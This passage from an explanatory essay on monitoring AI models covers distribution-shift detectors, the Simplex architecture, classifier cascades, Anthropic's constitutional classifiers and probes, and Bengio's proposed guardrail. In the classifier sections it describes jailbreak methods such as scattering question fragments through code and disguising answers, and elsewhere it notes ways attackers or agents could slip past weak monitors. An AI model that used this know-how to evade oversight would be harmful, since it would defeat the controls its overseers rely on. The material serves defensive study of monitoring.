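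| Other countries' patients | 20 | 88% | 51% | 36% |
| Other countries' patients | 50 | 100% | 98% | 66% |

The Mahalanobis detector flagged batches of new photographs no more often than normal batches, even though the model made nearly twice as many errors on the new photographs. Detectron picked up the change because it used the classification task itself to look for a difference.

However, these tests don't show that Detectron ignores harmless changes, because all three changes were harmful and the false alarm rate refers to batches with no change.

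### D3M

Detectron needs the original training data for as long as it runs, and it trains up to five more classifiers for every batch it checks. A hospital may have to delete the patient records or may not have the computers to train the classifiers. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor that avoids both requirements by building the alternative classifiers into the watched model.

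1. **Train.** Give the model a last layer that outputs a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of a single set of scores. The model's official answer comes from averaging over this distribution.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a random batch of held-out normal inputs and draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the distribution. Find the set that disagrees most with the official answers, and record its disagreement rate. Do this for 1,000 batches.
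3. **Deploy.** Compute the same maximum for each batch of new inputs, and flag the batch if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values.

Suppose each answer in a normal batch of 20 has a 5% chance of changing in any one draw. The largest disagreement among 5,000 draws is then usually six answers, and almost never more than seven. If the model is less sure about a new batch, so that each answer has a 20% chance of changing, the largest disagreement is usually about 11, and D3M flags the batch.

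As the example suggests, D3M measures the model's own uncertainty. Its draws for different inputs are independent, so no draw is a deliberate search for a rival classifier. Nguyen and colleagues present D3M as an approximation to an ideal version that does search for one, and their theorems are about the ideal version. If the model is confidently wrong, as the small network was when it classified dogs as trucks, D3M may detect nothing wrong.

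With batches of ten, D3M flagged 40% of the batches of new photographs, 89% of the batches from another hospital and 38% of the batches of heart patients from other countries. With batches of 200, it flagged at least 99% in all three cases. Its results on the heart patients varied greatly between training runs. With batches of 50, it flagged an average of 69% of them, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

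Nguyen and colleagues compare D3M with Detectron and find them about equally good, but the comparison favors D3M. They allowed D3M a false alarm rate of up to 10%, while their figures for the other methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. They also counted only training runs that kept false alarms below 10%, and chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful changes, which a developer couldn't do for an unforeseen change.

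### Hospital records over time

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a nearly harmless change. They used records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with about 900 features for each patient, to predict who would die within 14 days. A model trained on older records performed about as well on each half-year from 2018 to 2021, although those years include the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. D3M rarely raised an alarm, and did so less often than the comparison methods.

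In a second test, the model learned only from patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within the period. The researchers then mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. The model's performance fell clearly as the share of older patients rose, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best of the other methods. The test over time is better evidence for D3M, because nearly any monitor can detect such a large difference in age.

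Neither monitor can detect a change in the right answers when the inputs stay the same. If a new treatment saves patients whose records look just like those of patients who used to die, the model will predict too many deaths. Both methods assume that this kind of change doesn't happen, and detecting it would require labels.

### Monitors of the same kind as the model

Neither Detectron nor D3M needs a more powerful kind of model than the one it watches. Detectron trains copies of the watched model, and D3M adds little more than a different last layer. Detectron needs far more computation than the model, because it uses up to 500 short training runs before deployment and five for each batch afterwards. D3M needs only the model's normal computation and some random draws that take little computation.

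Detectron and D3M would behave differently with the classifier that looks only at the first pixel. If that classifier is a general image network that happened to learn a shortcut, Detectron's copies can use the other pixels and could easily learn to disagree about static. D3M's alternatives can't use the other pixels, because they are drawn from the features the model already computes, which discard everything except the first pixel. Detectron would fail too if the classifiers could only read one pixel. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that Detectron can miss harmful changes because it relies on the watched model's own class of classifiers. The discrepancy distance has the same weakness.

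A better model can even be easier to monitor. If the deployed model is wrong on 5% of normal inputs, another classifier with the same error rate can disagree with it on up to 10% of them. The ideal version of D3M can detect a change only if the classifiers can disagree more than they do on normal inputs. If the model is wrong on only 1%, they can disagree on at most 2%, so a smaller rise is easier to detect. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the number of new inputs needed is at most of order V/(ξ − 2e)², where e is the model's error rate, ξ is the largest increase in disagreement that the change allows, and V is the VC dimension of the set of classifiers that do well in training. For a ξ of 0.3, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% roughly halves this bound, even if V stays the same.

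Both methods are for classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. Two language models can word a reply differently and both be right, so disagreement between them is much weaker evidence of an error.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a tradition of making the monitor and its backup much simpler than the system they guard. Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

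*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. Then they check that each adjacent pair is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can need 499,500. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a human could take the fast program's place.

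A controller for a physical machine is harder to check, because it may be impossible to say whether a command is correct. Simplex checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller could still keep it safe. Consider a cart moving toward a wall at 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second, so that it needs 40 meters to stop. If the complex controller's command is to hold that speed for another tenth of a second, the cart will move 2 meters closer to the wall. At 43 meters from the wall, the monitor allows the command because 41 meters will remain. At 41 meters, only 39 would remain, so the monitor blocks the command and applies the brakes. The monitor uses one formula for the stopping distance and needs no information about how the complex controller makes its decisions.

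Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software developed for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle.

For this design to work, engineers must know this safe region and have a fallback that works anywhere inside it. The complex part must also be unable to corrupt the simple one, and the simple one must act in time. If ice under the cart means the brakes slow it by only 1 meter per second every second, it needs 200 meters to stop, and the monitor will brake far too late. Engineers now use the same design with AI as the complex controller. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid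 Systems*, criticize existing methods for designing the backup because they don't account for a deadline for bringing the system back on course.

A language model in open conversation has no known safe region. There is no equivalent of the stopping distance for a paragraph of advice, because its effects depend on who reads it and what they do next. It often has no safe fallback either. Refusing to answer is usually tolerable, but not when someone asks what to do about an overdose, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. (Passing a doubtful case to a stronger monitor is another possible fallback, but then the system needs that stronger monitor.)

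Developers can sometimes create both conditions for a narrow task. If an agent edits a copy of some files and has no network access, the safe region is the copy and the fallback is to delete it. A simple program can enforce those limits however capable the agent is, as long as the agent can't tamper with the program. The protection ends when somebody uses the edited files, because the program can't detect whether they contain sabotaged code.

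### A factory robot that can shut itself down

A factory robot has a much better fallback because it can usually just stop. Participants in an online forum discussed a robot that stops whenever an autoencoder can't compress what its camera sees. The autoencoder is trained on normal views of the factory, so it compresses and reconstructs similar views well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error therefore triggers the shutdown.

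If someone leaves a door open and lets in daylight, much of the image changes in brightness, the reconstruction is poor, and the robot stops. The light may have been harmless, but stopping unnecessarily only reduces production.

Now suppose the factory installs a machine driven by a new AI system, and it looks much like the existing ones. The autoencoder may reconstruct it well, so the robot carries on, even though the robot's training didn't cover the way this machine moves. A larger autoencoder wouldn't necessarily help, and might reconstruct the new machine even better. The monitor lacks the information that a machine's behavior is what matters. To detect the change, it would have to track movements over time or have a record that the factory had replaced the machine's software.

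A Simplex-style monitor could do without some of that knowledge. It could stop the robot whenever anything comes within a certain distance, whatever it is. But to choose the distance, the engineers have to assume a top speed for everything in the factory, and the new machine might be faster.

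## A cheap monitor that passes doubtful inputs to a stronger one

Unlike a factory robot, a language model often can't stop when something looks odd, but its monitor can pass the doubtful input to a stronger monitor. If few inputs are doubtful, even an expensive stronger monitor can add little to the total cost. Anthropic has built such a system for its Claude models, and Google DeepMind has tested a similar one for Gemini.

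### What two stages catch and what they cost

Suppose 100 of a million inputs are anomalous. A first stage with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 anomalies and 9,999 normal inputs. A second stage with the same rates checks only those 10,089 inputs. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, it flags 81 of the anomalies and about 100 of the normal inputs. About 45% of the final flags are real, compared with 0.9% after the first stage.

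Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much computation per input as the watched model, and the second uses 50%. If the first runs on every input and the second on about 1% of them, the average is 1% plus about 0.5%, or about 1.5% of the watched model's computation. Running the second stage on every input would use 50%.

In exchange, the cascade has lower recall, because the ten anomalies that the first stage misses never reach the second. Even a perfect second stage could catch only 90. The developer can lower the first stage's threshold to pass more inputs on. If the first stage then catches 98 anomalies and flags 5% of normal inputs, the second stage catches 88 anomalies and raises 500 false alarms, and total compute rises to 3.5%.

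Assuming that the two stages make independent errors is optimistic, because both may flag the same harmless inputs, such as chemistry homework. If the second stage confirms 20% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms remain, and only one final flag in 26 is real.

Correlated misses do no harm in a strict cascade. If both stages miss the same ten anomalies, the second stage confirms all of the other 90. Independent misses help only when either monitor can raise the alarm by itself. In that arrangement, the two monitors would catch 99 anomalies if their misses were independent and 90 if they were identical, but both would have to run on every input, and they would raise nearly 20,000 false alarms.

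None of these figures holds against an attacker, who can look for inputs that the first stage accepts as normal and therefore never sends to the second.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which had no cascade. One classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may help with, and used it to generate training examples. The rules might allow college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and led to refusals of an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

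*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got around the classifiers. One was to scatter fragments of a harmful question through computer code and have the model reassemble it. The other was to have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question.

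Anthropic therefore switched to a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together as the model writes the answer. This "exchange classifier" was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the original pair.

The next version was a cascade with two stages. The first was a model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute for each conversation it checks, the first uses about 0.33 per conversation and the second adds an average of 0.1, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute.

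### A first stage that reads the watched model's activations

The final version replaces the first-stage model with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the watched model's activations from every layer at each token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself needs about 54 billion, roughly 140,000 times as many.

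Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label applies to a whole conversation while the probe has to score it midway. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm there. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

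On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe alone did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Some of its skill came from a larger model, because its training labels were the outputs of a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose activations it read. But labels from Anthropic's usual process for generating examples worked about as well, so the probe didn't need labels from a model as large as Sonnet 4.

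When the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier also scores the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the total is 0.75, so with a refusal threshold of zero the system would refuse even though the classifier found nothing wrong. The classifier can't correct the probe when it misses a suspicious conversation, because the classifier runs only on conversations that pass the probe's threshold.

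Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three had trained on the same kind of data. Reading activations seems to have been enough to make the probe's errors different.

### Measured cost and protection

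Anthropic ran the final system for a month alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

The table compares the four designs. Computation is relative to the original pair of classifiers, not to the watched model. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

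| Design | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% as much computation as the watched model if that model is Claude Opus 4. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

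The evidence that the probe lowers cost is much stronger than the evidence that it improves protection. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Anthropic also changed the watched model and some of the questions between tests. It's safer to conclude that the probe made the cascade about eight times cheaper to run without making it noticeably weaker.

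No attack got the final system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. The same was true of the earlier cascade during its official test, but experts working outside that test later broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

The cascade also accounts for less of the drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to. Anthropic's newer implementation of the original design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

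### Known harms and unfamiliar inputs

These classifiers are guard models, because they learn from examples of harm that the developer has named. The attacks in the tests were new ways to disguise requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results show that a monitor that uses little compute can recognize a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form. The tests didn't measure its recall on a kind of harm not written into the constitution, or its false positive rate on harmless inputs unlike the current traffic.

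Google DeepMind tested inputs in unfamiliar forms more directly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. As with perplexity, averaging over a long text can hide the few tokens that matter. The researchers got better results by using the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens instead.

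In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe classifies inputs that score clearly high or clearly low, and a language model classifies those in between. A version that used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain difficult.

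The arrangement itself should carry over to anomaly detection. A developer could use a Mahalanobis detector as the first stage, since it uses the same activations as the probe and needs little more computation. Feng and colleagues' detector flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations, which would be intolerable if every flag led to a refusal. In a cascade, those conversations would only require some extra computation. If they made up 2% of traffic and the second stage used half as much computation as the watched model, checking them would add about 1%.

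The second stage would then have to decide whether an unfamiliar conversation is harmful, which a guard model trained on known harms may not be able to do. A general model with written instructions might do better, or a person could review the few cases that remain. No second stage can help with the kinds of failure that Feng and colleagues' detectors almost never flagged.

### Safeguards on newer models

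Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when a classifier detects such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Like the Simplex architecture, this setup falls back on a system that the developer considers less dangerous. After a false alarm, the user gets the older model's answer, which is less annoying than a refusal.

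At first the biology classifiers blocked nearly everything in their field. Anthropic explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A monitor needs little capability to recognize that a question is about biology, but a great deal to recognize what the person asking intends. Blocking the whole topic meant the classifiers didn't have to judge intent, but it also blocked legitimate biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August.

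Developers can also fix a classifier after someone finds a gap. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes a new classifier that blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This high recall on a known attack is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. In November 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a system that looks for misuse spread over many requests from one business customer, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. The system is meant for customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Anthropic had lacked access to these customers' earlier requests, and a stronger classifier wouldn't have provided it.

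### The dilemma of a single strong monitor

A developer could skip the cascade and run one strong monitor on every input. If that monitor is as capable as the watched model, it roughly doubles the computation required. A developer who trusts the monitor may do better to deploy it in place of the watched model. If the developer doesn't trust it, the monitor needs its own monitor, which is the regress that one of Christiano's commenters objected to. A weaker monitor avoids these problems but may miss something that the watched model understands, such as a request in a cipher.

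Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, described a similar dilemma on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. An AI agent could find loopholes in a small monitor, while a full-sized language model costs as much as the agent and may not be honest. He compared the larger monitor to a prison guard who can be corrupted.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. They suggest using it as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions, and they require it to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards" so that the agent can't easily get around it. Bengio repeated the requirement when he launched LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*).

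The guardrail would work in three steps.

1. List the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. Estimate the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. Block the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Suppose a rule forbids revealing patients' identities, and an agent proposes to publish their ages and postcodes. This is allowed if the rule covers only names, but not if it covers anything from which a reader could work out a name. The guardrail would block the action as long as the second interpretation is plausible.

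One part of the design is itself an anomaly monitor. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm in a situation X by dividing the probability that X and harm both occur by the probability of X. If the probability of X is one in a billion and each estimate may be off by about that much, the result could be almost any value. An agent could exploit this by describing a bizarre situation in which the guardrail happens to underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose rejecting questions whose premise is too improbable, or referring them to people.

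The cutoff could be hard to choose. A description with 40 independent, ordinary details, each with a 50% chance of occurring, has a probability below one in a trillion. A guardrail with a fixed cutoff might reject it just because it is long.

### Does the guardrail have to be as capable?

The 2025 requirement is about an agent trying to get past its guardrail, whereas an input monitor judges what users send. How capable an input monitor must be therefore depends more on the attackers than on the system it watches, although attackers may use a strong model to design their attacks.

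Bengio qualified the requirement in the interview, saying that a guardrail doesn't need as much computation as the agent because it specializes in predicting harm. He also agreed that building an equally capable guardrail would roughly double the cost. The two statements are compatible if the guardrail has to match the agent only in its understanding of harm. Anthropic's cascade is some evidence for this weaker requirement, because a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 helps guard the stronger Sonnet 4.5 without needing to write good code or plan a project.

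Disguising a request well enough to get past a weaker monitor also makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A more capable model would probably lose less accuracy, which would give attackers more room to use disguises that the model can read but the monitor can't.

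A monitor can make up for some weakness by taking longer, though more time won't help if it lacks the relevant information. Bengio and colleagues would let theirs reason at length about difficult cases before giving a probability. A cascade limits how much computation this adds. If only 1% of inputs reach the second stage, that stage can use ten times as much computation per input as the watched model and add only 10% to the total.

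Training a monitor differently might also compensate for lower capability. Rob Wiblin, the interview's host, pointed out that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, which is odd if Anthropic doesn't trust the model. He suggested that a much less intelligent monitor built in another way might at least be an independent judge, and Bengio agreed. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly recommends supplementing Scientist AI's predictions with varied and partly independent controls.

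Bengio calls it hopeless to rely on independence alone against an agent that trains specifically to defeat its guardrail. He would train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit situations where the guardrail is uncertain. He would also have the guardrail reject a question when it detects that its own answer is unreliable. That works only if the guardrail can detect its own uncertainty, which the small image network failed to do when it confidently labelled dogs as trucks. When he gave the interview, even a rough first version of the system was only planned.

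### A model that checks its own conversations

The watched model can also be the monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to judge whether the conversation involves a harmful request. Claude gives a brief verdict, with the type of harm and a priority for human review.

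This provides a monitor that is exactly as capable as the watched model and improves whenever the model does. It uses a small fraction of the usual compute because the model has already processed the conversation. If the conversation has 10,000 tokens and the instruction and verdict total 100, the model has to process only 1% more tokens.

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude any misuse it missed. Self-assessment has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This is more encouraging than the 78% figure for detecting unforeseen kinds of harm, though Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how much misuse still goes unnoticed.

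The theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't rule out self-assessment, because it isn't an outside filter. But a jailbreak that leads Claude to see a request as innocent may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several.
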